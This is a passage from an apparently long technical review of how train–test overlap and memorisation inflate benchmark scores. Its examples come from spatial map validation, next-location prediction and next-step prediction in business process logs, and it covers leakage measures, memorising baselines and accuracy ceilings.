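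The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports further support for the theory from language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features that it has seen separately. Only a test with enough such combinations would show whether a given predictor benefits this way.

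### A similar dispute about maps

Ecologists disagree about the same choice when they test maps. To map the amount of living wood in a forest, for instance, they measure it at a limited number of places, train a model on climate and satellite data for those places, and predict the rest. Places near each other tend to be alike, so a randomly chosen test point often closely resembles a training point. Spatial cross-validation avoids this by holding out whole blocks of land or by removing all training points within a certain distance of the test point. Whether a map looks useful can depend on the test method. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of forests in central Africa in which the model explained 14% to 53% of the variation, depending on how the researchers tested it.

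Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that the strict methods are too pessimistic. They treated an existing map of a 928 by 1,642 kilometre area of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They then drew 500 sample points, trained a model on them, and compared several estimates of its error with the real one. They repeated this 500 times for each way of choosing the points. When the points were spread over the area, ordinary random cross-validation was almost exactly right, while spatial cross-validation overestimated the error. The version that removed all training points within 350 kilometres of a test point greatly overestimated the error in every case. When the points lay in clusters, random cross-validation was too optimistic, because each test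 point had training points nearby and most of the map did not.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend drawing a separate random sample of test points from the whole area, even if some of them fall close to training points. Such a sample contains easy and hard locations in the same proportions as the map. The weakest premise in the defence of overlap is that the test resembles the actual task, and the random draw ensures that it does.

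Few mapmakers have such a sample, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) reply in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*. The measurements behind global maps are concentrated in Europe and North America, where they cluster around places scientists have studied intensively. Meyer and Pebesma want the test to recreate the conditions under which the model fills in the map, which with clustered data means keeping training and test points apart. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) goes further and concludes that estimates are most accurate when the points are separated until no spatial dependence remains.

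The critics returned to the problem in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). Linnenbrink and colleagues list that study among several that found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered samples, and spatial cross-validation too pessimistic unless the samples were strongly clustered.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four arrangements of sample points, ranging from uniformly random to entirely outside the region to be mapped. They also tried an adaptive method that measures how far places on the map are from their nearest sample point, then divides the sample so that test points are about as far from their nearest training points. This method gave reliable estimates in three of the four arrangements. In the fourth, where the model had to predict a new region, even the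 adaptive and spatial methods made the map look more accurate than it was.

For a log, the corresponding measure is how closely new cases match stored ones. An office could check what share of last month's applications had a match in its older records, and weight the accuracies on seen and unseen cases accordingly. But if the office plans to introduce a kind of loan that isn't in the log, no split of the log will show how well the predictor would handle it.

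## Measuring overlap and scoring seen and unseen cases separately

Before scoring seen and unseen cases separately, a researcher must decide which cases count as seen. Two loan applications that went through the same steps on different days are the same input if only the steps matter, but different if the dates matter too. This choice affects both the share of unseen cases and the accuracy on them.

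### When two inputs are the same

Pfeiffer and colleagues note that almost every prefix in an office log is unique if the comparison includes details such as the time of each event, but most prefixes repeat if it includes only step names. They compared prefixes by step names alone because the earlier steps largely determine the next one, and because many predictors receive only step names. Even predictors that use time often receive a coarser version, such as the weekday or the time since the previous event.

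A sensible default is to compare inputs in the form the predictor receives. If it uses step names and weekdays, two prefixes match only if they have the same names and the same weekdays, which makes matches rarer. With ten kinds of step, there are 100 possible two-step prefixes, but 2,500 if each step also carries one of five weekdays. A predictor may also receive only part of the prefix. If it receives only the last two steps, ABC is the same input as ACBC, an application for which the office repeated the credit check.

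This default doesn't work well for comparing predictors that take different inputs, because each would have its own set of unseen cases. In that situation, it is better to sort the test cases once, for example by step names, and score every predictor on the same two groups. The researcher should also fix the sorting rule before looking at the scores, since a different rule can move the hardest cases from one group to the other.

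Exact matching is too strict for measured quantities. Applications for 12,450 and 12,451 euros are different inputs, but the correct answer is almost certainly the same for both. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) notes that raw GPS readings rarely match exactly because of measurement noise, so researchers usually divide the map into cells and treat each cell as one place. Larger cells produce more matches. *Mixing individual and collective behaviors to predict out-of-routine mobility* (Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues, 2025) divides five American cities into rectangles of about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres, and reports similar patterns with 153-metre squares and with small hexagons.

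Researchers can also measure overlap by counting the test cases that lie within a set distance of a training case. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) does this for NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for self-driving cars, and finds that 89.6% of test scenes in the original split lie within four metres of a training scene.

### Counting the repeated inputs

Once there is a rule, example leakage is a simple share:

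example leakage = number of test inputs that also occur in training ÷ number of test inputs

In the toy log, one of the two test traces also occurs in training, so trace overlap is 50%. But the predictor receives prefixes, and all five test prefixes occur in training, so example leakage is 5 ÷ 5 = 100%. Reporting only trace overlap would make this test look half new, although it contains no new inputs.

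The count should include every test example, even when several have the same input. Suppose a test set consists of 99 copies of one prefix that occurs in training and a single prefix that does not. Example leakage is 99%, but counting distinct prefixes would give 50%. The formula that Pfeiffer and colleagues print can also undercount, because it uses the intersection of two multisets (collections that may contain the same item several times). The usual intersection includes each item the smaller of the numbers of times it occurs in the two collections. If AC occurred three times in the test set and once in training, it would count once. Their definition in words counts all three occurrences, as the seen share requires.

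Example leakage counts a test example as seen if its input occurs in training, even with a different label. In the toy log, AC leads to B in training but to D in the test, so only four of the five test examples occur in training with the same label. When example leakage is high, a predictor could therefore look up an answer for most test inputs, but the answer may be wrong.

Splitting the score also reduces its precision. If 98% of 10,000 test examples are seen, only 200 remain to measure accuracy on unseen ones. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error on those 200 is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points on the whole test set, and it is larger if many of them come from the same few traces. A two-point difference between models on the unseen cases would therefore be very weak evidence that one is better. Researchers who publish the two accuracies should also publish the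 number of examples used to compute each.

### Forecasting the unseen share

A researcher can estimate how many cases will be new before splitting the log. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, uses only the items that occur exactly once:

estimated unseen share = number of items that occur once ÷ total number of items

Before the split, the toy log has ten traces. ABCD occurs six times, ABD twice, and ACBD and ACD once each. Two of the ten traces occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next application takes a new route is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%.

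Removing one trace from the log shows why this works. The other nine lack a copy only if that trace occurred once. Removing each trace in turn gives two new routes in ten attempts, which is the Good–Turing estimate.

The same calculation works for prefixes. The ten traces produce 27 prefixes, and only ACB occurs once, so the estimate is 1 ÷ 27, or about 4%. If prefixes also had to match on exact times, every prefix would occur once and the estimate would be 100%. How much of the same log counts as new therefore depends heavily on the matching rule.

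The forecast is an average, so it may be far off for a small test set. If the researcher repeatedly drew two of the ten traces at random for testing, on average 22% of the test traces would have no copy in training. This is slightly more than 20% because both copies of ABD sometimes land in the test set. The share was 50% in the split used here, and with two test traces it could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

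*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) applies this kind of estimate to event logs, using methods ecologists developed to estimate how many species they have not yet found. According to the paper, a small sample may contain no item that occurs exactly once, and the estimate then wrongly implies that nothing is missing.

The estimate also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, so a large error can reveal that the source has changed. Suppose the office's records up to June give an estimate of 5%, but 30% of the applications in July take new routes. If the office handles hundreds of applications a month, that gap is too large to be chance, and the office has probably changed its procedure.

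### Measuring partial overlap

Exact matching divides test trajectories into only two groups, seen and unseen. A trajectory that differs from a training trajectory by one stop counts as unseen, as does one through a part of town that is absent from the training set, even though the first is much closer to the training data. For next-location prediction, Luca and colleagues used three measures of partial overlap. Each compares a test trajectory R with a training trajectory P and gives a number between 0 and 1. The overlap of R with the training set is the highest value across all training trajectories.

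Jaccard similarity compares the sets of places and ignores their order:

J(R, P) = |R ∩ P| ÷ |R ∪ P|

J is the number of places that occur in both trajectories divided by the number that occur in at least one. The formula printed in the paper is (|P ∪ R| − |P ∩ R|) ÷ |P ∪ R|, which equals 1 − J. This is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 when the trajectories have no place in common. Bontorin and colleagues repeat the formula, but it is probably only a misprint. For almost every test trajectory, at least one training trajectory has no place in common with it, so the highest distance would be 1 for nearly all of the test trajectories and the researchers could not have sorted them into bands.

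The second measure takes order into account. It finds the longest series of places that occurs in both trajectories in the same order, possibly with other places in between. Let f(i, j) be the length of this series for the first i places of P and the first j places of R. Then

- f(i, j) = 0 if i = 0 or j = 0
- f(i, j) = f(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if the i-th place of P is the j-th place of R
- f(i, j) = the larger of f(i − 1, j) and f(i, j − 1) otherwise

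The overlap is the final value of f divided by the length of R. Luca and colleagues use the name "longest common subtrajectory", but the formula allows gaps, so it calculates what computer scientists call the longest common subsequence.

Overlap from the end is the number of consecutive matching places, counted backwards from the last place of each trajectory, divided by the length of R. It is the strictest of the three measures when the trajectories differ near the end.

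The test trace ACD from the toy log illustrates the differences:

| Measure | Closest training trace | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | none | – | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | ABCD or ACBD | 3 shared steps ÷ 4 steps in all | 0.75 |
| Longest common subsequence | ABCD or ACBD | A, C and D in order ÷ 3 steps | 1 |
| Overlap from the end | ABCD | D and C match, then A differs from B: 2 ÷ 3 | 0.67 |

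The longest common subsequence allows gaps, so it can give full overlap for a trace that does not occur in training. It tends to be high when training trajectories are long, because a long trajectory contains many short ones with gaps. Jaccard similarity tends to be low when training trajectories are long. If a test trip has three places and a training trip has the same three among thirty, their Jaccard similarity is 0.1.

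All three formulas apply to complete trajectories, which include the places that the model has to predict. If researchers use them as written, the overlap depends partly on the answer. For example, if the input AC is followed by D, the complete trace is ACD and its overlap from the end is 0.67. If the same input is followed by B, the trace is ACB and the overlap is 0, because every training trace ends in D. Cases whose answers resemble the training data would then end up in the high-overlap bands, where accuracy would be high partly because of how the cases were sorted. Calculating overlap from the inputs alone avoids this.

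### Next-location predictors scored by overlap

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel set a precedent for dividing test sets by overlap in 2020, when they did it for popular collections of factual questions used in question answering. According to Luca and colleagues' summary, 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in training, and every model did worse on questions whose answers it could not have memorised.

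Luca and colleagues applied the idea to five public data sets. Three contain social network check-ins, one from Gowalla and two from Foursquare (New York and Tokyo). The other two contain GPS tracks of taxis in Porto and San Francisco, with 500 taxis in each city. The five data sets range from about 12,500 trajectories in New York to about 103,000 in San Francisco.

The researchers tested five neural networks that process a trajectory as a sequence. The simplest was a plain recurrent network (RNN), which carries a memory from one place to the next. ST-RNN adds the time and distance between places, LSTPM combines short-term and long-term habits, and DeepMove and STAN use attention, which picks out the relevant parts of a person's history. For comparison, the researchers added a Markov chain because it can only summarise its training data. It counts how often each place followed another and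 predicts the places that most often followed the current one.

For each measure, they sorted the test trajectories into five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% overlap. The table gives top-five accuracy for the bands of Jaccard similarity, in percent, with the range of the five neural networks beside the Markov chain:

| Data set | All: Markov | All: neural | 0–20%: Markov | 0–20%: neural | 80–100%: Markov | 80–100%: neural |
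|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 12.9 | 11.0–19.2 | 10.8 | 9.3–12.4 | 77.6 | 76.4–81.3 |
| Foursquare New York | 24.5 | 21.3–26.4 | 4.5 | 2.6–7.6 | 88.9 | 74.0–87.5 |
| Foursquare Tokyo | 21.6 | 18.3–22.5 | 4.3 | 2.0–5.1 | 85.6 | 78.3–85.7 |
| Porto taxis | 30.9 | 41.0–45.3 | 11.3 | 6.6–10.3 | 48.2 | 63.8–65.1 |
| San Francisco taxis | 24.2 | 28.1–31.4 | 16.9 | 18.4–20.1 | 58.3 | 60.1–61.4 |

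Accuracy rises steeply with overlap on every data set and for every model. An overall score of about 25% in New York combines trips the models almost always get wrong with trips they usually get right.

Luca and colleagues summarise the contrast as at most 5% accuracy on unseen trajectories and at least 90% on those with high overlap, but this describes only some of their results. On the Porto data, no model exceeds 70% even in the highest band, whichever measure defines it. Scores in the lowest band range from 1% to 41%, and they depend heavily on the measure. For STAN on the Porto data, accuracy in the lowest band is 10% by Jaccard similarity, 33% by longest common subsequence and 41% by overlap from the end. Researchers could report any of these figures as STAN's accuracy on "novel" trips.

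A second conclusion, that neural networks do worse than the Markov chain on novel trips, is stronger than the results support. They support the weaker claim that networks often have little or no advantage over simple counts on unfamiliar trips. Five data sets and three measures give 15 lowest bands. The Markov chain beats all five networks in two of them, Porto by Jaccard similarity and Tokyo by overlap from the end, and these are the only two where STAN, usually the best network, loses to it. It beats some of the networks in six bands and none in the remaining seven.

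On the Porto data as a whole, the Markov chain is 10 to 14 percentage points behind the networks, probably because taxis there report their position every 15 seconds and the current position alone does not show which way a taxi is heading. A network can infer the direction from previous positions. Part of its advantage may still come from memorised routes, since the gap is large in the high Jaccard bands and disappears in the lowest.

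The Markov chain's scores also show that trips in the lowest Jaccard band, with up to 20% overlap, can still include familiar steps from one place to the next. A chain has no counts to use for a place it has never encountered, yet this one is right 17% of the time in that band in San Francisco.

### How much of the overlap came from the split

Luca and colleagues report that between 43% and 72% of test trajectories shared at least half their points with training trajectories. They attribute this to random splitting, but their method section describes a split by time within each user's record. If they used that split, the overlap came from people returning to the same places, not from shuffling.

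The figures for Gowalla suggest that the overlap shares and the accuracies may not come from the same split. The overall accuracy should be an average of the band accuracies, weighted by how many predictions fall in each band. The Markov chain scored 12.9% overall, 10.8% in the lowest Jaccard band and at least 32.3% in every band above 40% overlap. If w is the share of predictions in those upper bands, then

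12.9 ≥ 32.3w + 10.8(1 − w)

so w can be at most about 10%. The longest common subsequence gives a limit of about 30%, which is still below the reported minimum of 43%. Another possible explanation is that the trajectories with high overlap were short and contributed few predictions. In either case, the share of overlapping trajectories is a poor guide to how much they affect the score. A benchmark should report the share of test examples in each band.

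### What re-ranking gained

The researchers also tried to improve predictions for unfamiliar trips. They trained a small second network to combine each network's scores for the possible next places with known regularities of human movement. For example, people prefer short distances, and some mostly return to a few places while others keep exploring.

The largest reported relative improvement is 96%, for the plain recurrent network on New York trips with low Jaccard overlap. Its accuracy rose from 2.6% to 5.1%, so it was still wrong about 19 times out of 20. It was only slightly better than the Markov chain, which scored 4.5% without such help. STAN also gained 2.5 percentage points in the low-overlap band, but this was only a 33% improvement because it started from 7.6%.

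The largest gain in percentage points for that overlap measure was on Gowalla, where LSTPM rose from 11.3% to 18.2%. On the taxi data, the gains in the lowest bands were at most about 3 points, whichever measure defined the band. The second network adds information that the original models missed, but the relative figures make it look more effective than it is.

### Memory or difficulty

Luca and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy that the networks memorise trajectories and do not generalise. However, trips with low overlap may also be harder for any model to predict. A person who leaves home at eight on a Monday is probably going to work, but the same person could go to many places on a free afternoon in an unfamiliar district. Even the best possible predictor would be less accurate on the second trip.

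Bontorin and colleagues, who include three of the earlier study's four researchers, studied this using GPS data from January and February 2020 for Boston, New York, Phoenix, New Orleans and Seattle. They trained on the earliest 80% of each person's daily trajectories and tested on the rest. They measured overlap as the longest common subsequence between a test trajectory and that person's own history, so low overlap meant the person had departed from their routine.

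They compared two Markov chains. The individual chain counts only the person's own past movements, and the collective chain counts everyone's. They also combined the two:

combined = (1 − S) × individual + S × collective

Here S measures how unpredictable the person's next move from the current place has been, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the person always went to the same destination, S is 0 and the model uses only the individual chain. If they have never left from that place before, S is 1 and it uses only the collective one. The table gives the range of top-five accuracy over the five cities, in percent:

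| Model | All trips | 0–20% overlap | 80–100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual chain | 55–68 | 4–7 | 98–99 |
| Collective chain | 50–65 | 36–49 | 73–89 |
| Combined | 66–74 | 32–41 | 91–95 |

The individual chain falls from nearly perfect to nearly useless as overlap declines (from 98% to 7% in New York), as one would expect from a record of one person's habits. The collective chain also does much worse on trips with low overlap, falling from 73% to 40% in New York. It depends mostly on other people's movements, so memorising this person's routine can explain little of that drop. Trips with low overlap therefore seem to be harder to predict in themselves, perhaps because they have more plausible destinations. But the individual chain's drop in New York is almost three times as large as the collective chain's.

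These results also show that unfamiliar trips are more predictable than they earlier seemed. Predictions based on other people's movements included the right destination among five guesses 36% to 49% of the time. These figures can't be compared with the accuracies on Foursquare, where a model has to predict the exact venue rather than a rectangle of less than a square kilometre. But they show that a trip may still be predictable even if one type of model scores poorly on it. The recurrent network that Bontorin and colleagues tested scored close to the combined model overall but did poorly on trips with low overlap.

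The individual chain's pre-pandemic score in the lowest band also showed that it was less able than the collective chain to cope with a change of routine. The overall score hid this weakness, because in New York the individual chain beat the collective one by 59% to 51% on all trips before the pandemic. When the researchers trained the chains on data from before the pandemic declaration and tested them on the following month, the individual chain scored 48% and the collective one 55%. By July and August the individual chain had fallen to 29%, while the collective one still scored 52%.

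### Familiar inputs and familiar answers

A case can also be familiar because its answer occurs in the person's history, even if the sequence leading up to it does not. *A Foundational Individual Mobility Prediction Model based on Open-Source Large Language Models* (2025) sorts test cases by how often the true destination appears in the input sequence. On Foursquare New York, its model, MoBLLM, was right 93% of the time when the destination made up more than half of that sequence, 25% of the time when it made up at most a fifth, and never when it did not appear. This last group was only 1.6% of the New York cases, so failing on all of them would barely change a model's overall score. On Geolife, a collection of GPS tracks, the group was 12.4% of cases, and MoBLLM was right on less than 1% of them.

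Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, found a similar contrast with a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. They gave it up to six days of movements for each of 1,000 residents of Shenzhen and asked it to rank 100 possible next destinations. The person had been to the true destination before in 55.3% of cases. The model ranked it first in 33.1% of those cases, but in only 0.4% of cases where the destination was new. A simple rule that ranked places by how often and how recently the person had visited them ranked the true destination first in 33.0% of all cases, compared with 18.5% for the language model.

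The researchers had not trained the language model on the Shenzhen data. They included each person's history in the prompt, so the model's advantage on familiar destinations did not come from trips memorised during training. A large gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases is therefore not enough to show that a model has memorised its training set.

The 0.4% is also partly a result of how Wang and colleagues built the lists. Each list contained the 99 places nearest to the person plus the true destination, so choosing at random would have been right 1% of the time. The true destination was the farthest of the 100 places in 61.7% of the lists, and the language model tended to pick nearby places, which lowered its score. A rule that always picked the farthest place was right 61.6% of the time, better than any of the predictors tested. When the researchers instead filled the lists with popular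 places, the language model beat the frequency rule by 64.3% to 43.8% on a subset of 300 people. Scoring seen and unseen cases separately therefore does not remove errors caused by other faults in the benchmark.

### Testing for memory directly

Researchers can also test whether a model has memorised particular trajectories. Kouam and colleagues did this to study privacy, using simple and neural models and three sets of mobile phone data. They compared the probability a model assigned to each training trajectory with the probabilities it assigned to trajectories that had a similar pattern of movement but were not in its training data. If the model had learned only the general pattern, these probabilities should be about the same. In some settings, up to 85% of the training trajectories showed strong signs of memorisation, and the signs were strongest for people with regular routines.

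This is better evidence of memorisation than a drop in accuracy, but it does not measure how much memorisation adds to a test score. Each model had only 2,000 training trajectories, which may have made individual trips easier to memorise than in a larger set. A model may also favour a training trajectory partly because it has learned the places in that trajectory better than those in the comparison group.

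Researchers can estimate the effect of overlap on the score more directly by training two versions of a model, one on data that include close matches to the test cases and one on data without them, and comparing their scores on those test cases. Since both versions face the same test cases, the cases' difficulty cannot explain a difference between the scores. Feldman and Zhang used the same principle with images when they removed memorised training examples and measured the loss on similar test images.

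*Don't Test Where You Trained* takes this approach with driving. The paper introduces a geographic split of NAVSIMv1 that reduces the share of test scenes near a training scene from 89.6% to 0.2%, while keeping all four cities and rare situations such as roundabouts in each part. The original split inflated the driving scores of all the camera- and sensor-based models tested. Models trained on it did better than those trained on the new split mainly in places that a training drive had passed, and no better elsewhere, so the advantage seems to come from memorizing places. In one Las Vegas scene, a model trained on the original split predicted a road outside the camera's view, at a spot where training drives had passed.

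## Building a memorising baseline: next-step prediction in business process logs

Training every model twice, with and without close matches to the test cases, takes a lot of computing. A quicker check is to build a memorising baseline, which only stores or counts what occurred in training, and score it on the same test set. If a neural network does no better than the baseline, its score is no evidence that it has learned more than the baseline. Business process logs suit this check because they record named steps, which a computer can count in seconds.

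### Lookup tables and counts

The whole-prefix lookup table that Abb and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Cut every training trace into prefixes, each with the step that came next.
2. For each distinct prefix, count how often each step followed it.
3. If a test prefix is in the table, predict the step that most often followed it.
4. If it is not, look only at its last event and predict the step that most often followed that event in training.

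The last-event count, which Weytjens and Weber used, applies the rule in step 4 to every test prefix. If N(a, y) is the number of times step y came directly after step a in training, then

prediction after a = the step y with the largest N(a, y)

This is the Markov chain from the studies of human mobility, except that it makes one guess instead of five.

An n-gram model predicts each event from the n − 1 events before it, so a three-event model, or trigram, uses the last two. Pfeiffer and colleagues built a trigram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing, a method from language processing that draws on fewer preceding events when there is too little data on the longer sequence. They describe the model as using only the last event if the last two never appeared in that order in the training data.

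All five test prefixes in the toy log also occur in training, so the lookup table never needs its fallback. It still gets only three of the five right, while the last-event count gets four:

| Test prefix | Right answer | Steps after this prefix in training | Lookup table | Steps after the last event in training | Last-event count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B 7, C 1 | B | B 7, C 1 | B |
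| AB | C | C 5, D 2 | C | C 5, D 3 | C |
| ABC | D | D 5 | D | D 5, B 1 | D |
| A | C | B 7, C 1 | B (wrong) | B 7, C 1 | B (wrong) |
| AC | D | B 1 | B (wrong) | D 5, B 1 | D |

The prefix A occurs twice in the test with different answers, so any predictor that sees only the steps must get one of them wrong. The table's error on AC is avoidable. It predicts B because the only training application that began with AC still needed an income check. The last-event count pools all six training cases in which something followed a credit check, and five of those went straight to the decision, so it predicts the decision.

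A longer memory is therefore not always better, because fewer training cases match a longer history. AC occurs only once in the training data, so the three-event model, like the lookup table, predicts B and scores 3/5. A researcher could require a minimum number of occurrences before using a table entry. With a minimum of two, the lookup table would fall back on the last event for AC and score 4/5.

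Another remedy is to mix the two memories. If the longer one has weight λ, then after AC

score of B = λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 1/6

score of D = λ × 0 + (1 − λ) × 5/6

The baseline predicts D if λ is below 0.4. The best weight or minimum count depends on the log, so researchers should choose it using a validation set.

### The accuracy ceiling

To find out how much room a test leaves for improvement, Abb and colleagues calculated the accuracy of an oracle that knows the test answers but must give the same answer whenever the prefix is the same. For each prefix, it gives the answer that is most common in the test set. If n(x, y) is the number of test examples with prefix x and answer y, and N is the number of all test examples, then

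accuracy ceiling = (1 ÷ N) × the sum over all prefixes x of the largest n(x, y)

In the toy log, the oracle correctly predicts one of the two examples with prefix A and all three others, so the ceiling is 4/5. The last-event count already reaches this ceiling. Perfect accuracy can therefore be impossible even with complete overlap.

Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Simple Agents*, tested predictors on artificial sequences with a known ceiling, the highest average accuracy any predictor can achieve. One kind of sequence is made of AAB and BBA blocks, each chosen with equal probability. The first letter of a block can be guessed correctly only half the time, but it determines the other two, so the ceiling is (1/2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 83.3%. A five-event model, which predicts each event from the previous four, scored 83.3%. If that score were reported without the ceiling, there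 would seem to be plenty of room for a better model.

The ceiling applies only to predictors with the same inputs. A network that also receives the loan amount might be able to predict which applicants need an income check, and could then get both test examples with prefix A right.

The ceiling calculated from the oracle is also too high when prefixes are rare. Suppose the next step is a fair coin toss, so that no model can predict it more than half the time on average. The oracle is still right 100% of the time for a prefix that occurs once in the test set, and 75% of the time on average for one that occurs twice. If every prefix in the log is unique, the calculated ceiling is 100%, however unpredictable the process is.

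A predictor that has learned only from the training set has no such advantage. If the office has not changed and the predictor uses only step names, its expected accuracy can't exceed the true ceiling. Apart from chance variation, the true ceiling therefore lies between the best such predictor's score and the oracle's. If a lookup table scores close to the oracle, the true ceiling must be close to both scores.

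### A lookup table beside a neural network

Abb and colleagues compared their lookup table with the MPPN, a neural network that also uses details such as times and employees. They used the five public logs in which they had found example leakage above 80%, all common in next-activity prediction research. Leakage was close to 100% in two of these logs, Helpdesk and MobIS. For each log, they made five random splits and one chronological split.

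On Helpdesk and MobIS, the lookup table and the MPPN had the same accuracy, almost at the ceiling. On the other three logs, the MPPN was a few percentage points ahead. Details such as times and employees could account for this whole gap, since earlier work had found that they raise accuracy by a few points. Abb and colleagues point out that the lead therefore need not come from better handling of new prefixes.

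They conclude that the task in these logs is trivial and that much of the apparent progress in the field may be illusory. The results support the narrower conclusion that a test can't show whether a table or a network is better once both have reached the ceiling. The comparison included only one network, although the researchers note that many others had scored about the same on these logs.

Pfeiffer and colleagues, including all four people who wrote the earlier paper, repeated the comparison with the three-event model. The three-event model almost matched the MPPN on many of the logs. On Helpdesk, nearly all test prefixes occurred in training, yet the ceiling was below 80%. The researchers had expected the ceiling to be at least as high as example leakage, but they found no relation between the two. There is no reason to expect one, because leakage counts repeated inputs, whereas the ceiling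 depends on how often identical inputs have different answers.

Because of the low ceilings, Pfeiffer and colleagues prefer cross-entropy, which uses the probabilities a model gives to each step. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the step that happened, so lower values are better. In their example, steps D and E run in parallel, so either can come next, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.47 and 0.51. The model therefore predicts E, and if D comes next 450 times and E 500 times, its accuracy is 52.6%. If E later comes next only 250 times, accuracy drops to 35.7%, although the model still describes the process fairly well. Cross-entropy rises only from 0.71 to 0.73.

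The baseline needs smoothing under this measure. Without it, the lookup table gives D a probability of zero after AC. Because −log 0 is infinite, a single such case would make the whole score infinite.

### How much of the prefix a baseline needs

A lookup table with a fallback may owe its score to repeated prefixes or to the fallback. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2024), in *A Framework for Streaming Event-Log Prediction in Business Processes*, tested versions with and without one. Without a fallback, the table has no answer for a new prefix. The other version used a table entry only if the prefix had occurred at least ten times, and otherwise counted what had followed the last four or six events. The researchers trained on 70% of the traces and included the end of a case among the steps to predict. Accuracies are in percent:

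| Log | Lookup table, no fallback | Lookup table with fallback | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (hospital patients) | 43.3 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| BPI12 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| BPI13 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 70.9 |
| BPI14 | 33.0 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| BPI17 | 70.3 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| BPI18 | 37.7 | 76.6 | 82.1 |
| BPI19 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

The table with a fallback comes within one percentage point of the LSTM on four of the seven logs. Repeated whole prefixes can't fully explain this. On BPI18, the table alone was right on only 37.7% of the examples, so the fallback supplied more than half of the correct answers. The last few steps are usually enough to predict the next one, even when the case's full sequence of steps is new.

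The same experiments show that too long a memory can reduce accuracy. On the Sepsis log, which has only 1,050 cases, a model with a memory of four events scored 61.8% and one with a memory of seven scored 52.8%. Both used a shorter memory only when the longer history had never occurred in the training data, so a history that had occurred just once could produce a wrong prediction, as AC does in the toy log. On BPI17, which has about 30 times as many cases, the longer memory did not reduce accuracy.

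The evidence for the neural network is clearest on BPI18, where it beats the lookup table by 5.5 points. This suggests that the network uses information from earlier steps that the table's counts miss. BPI18 also has the longest cases of the seven logs, with 57 events on average.

### Simulated logs with only unseen prefixes

Pfeiffer and colleagues went on to test directly whether networks can handle new prefixes. They simulated 18 logs of 10,000 cases each, and split them so that no test example had occurred in training in the respect they wanted to study. In some logs, the test contained a new order of parallel steps or a new number of repetitions. In others it contained a new price, a new employee or a step that the training set lacked. They used the MPPN and an LSTM that received only step names. The table gives accuracy on training prefixes and on unseen test prefixes for a selection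 of the logs, in percent:

| What is new in the test prefix | LSTM, training | LSTM, unseen | MPPN, training | MPPN, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of parallel steps, predicting what comes after them | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Order of parallel steps, predicting the next of them | 52.3 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 49.5 |
| Number of repetitions, predicting whether they go on | 92.2 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 82.9 |
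| A price that never occurred in training | 54.0 | 55.3 | 96.9 | 90.9 |
| One unknown step | 88.6 | 85.7 | 99.7 | 84.2 |
| Two unknown steps | 88.5 | 75.0 | 99.8 | 56.1 |

The LSTM's 52.6% in the second row, although low, is about as good as possible. Five of the steps can come in any order, and an unseen prefix already contains one to four of them, because every case is identical up to the first of the five. If all orders are equally common, the best guess has a 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1 chance of being right, depending on how many of the five remain, which averages 52%. The LSTM's probabilities confirm that it had learned this pattern. Once one of the five steps had occurred, it gave each of the other four a probability between 22% and 30%, and almost nothing to any other step.

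Unknown steps were the hardest to handle. The researchers suggest that the networks could still rely partly on position, having learned which step usually comes fourth or fifth. With two unknown steps in the prefix, this was no longer enough for the MPPN, which made only 56.1% of its predictions correctly. In a harder log that combined new orders and repetitions with unknown steps, employees and prices, the MPPN's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 57.0%, while the LSTM, which doesn't use employees or prices, stayed at about 75%. The extra inputs helped the MPPN on familiar cases but made it more vulnerable to new ones.

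The researchers conclude that the networks generalise well in almost all scenarios. However, they did not score a memorising baseline on these unseen prefixes, and a simple count would have passed some of the tests. In the simpler log with repetitions, traces look like ABCDDDEFG, where D can occur up to 25 times. In one test, the only events to predict are F and G. F always follows E, and G always follows F, so the last-event count would also score 100%, however many times D had occurred.

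The test in the first row of the table is harder for the last-event count. Any of the five parallel steps can come last, so the last event doesn't show whether the office has finished them all. The network must have learned either to keep track of the completed steps or that the next stage always begins at the ninth event. Either method uses more than the last event, but only the first would still work if the office added an optional step earlier.

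### Leaving out whole variants

A stricter test asks whether a network can produce a complete route that it has never encountered. Peeperkorn, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt (2022), in *Can deep neural networks learn process model structure?*, simulated six simple processes and listed the variants of each, meaning the different orders of steps that it allows. They removed all traces of one variant from the log, trained an LSTM on the rest, and used it to generate a new log of the same size. The LSTM began with an empty trace, and at each point the researchers drew the next step at random from its predicted probabilities. They then measured how often the missing variant appeared:

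generalisation = number of times the variant was generated, up to its number in the test set ÷ number in the test set

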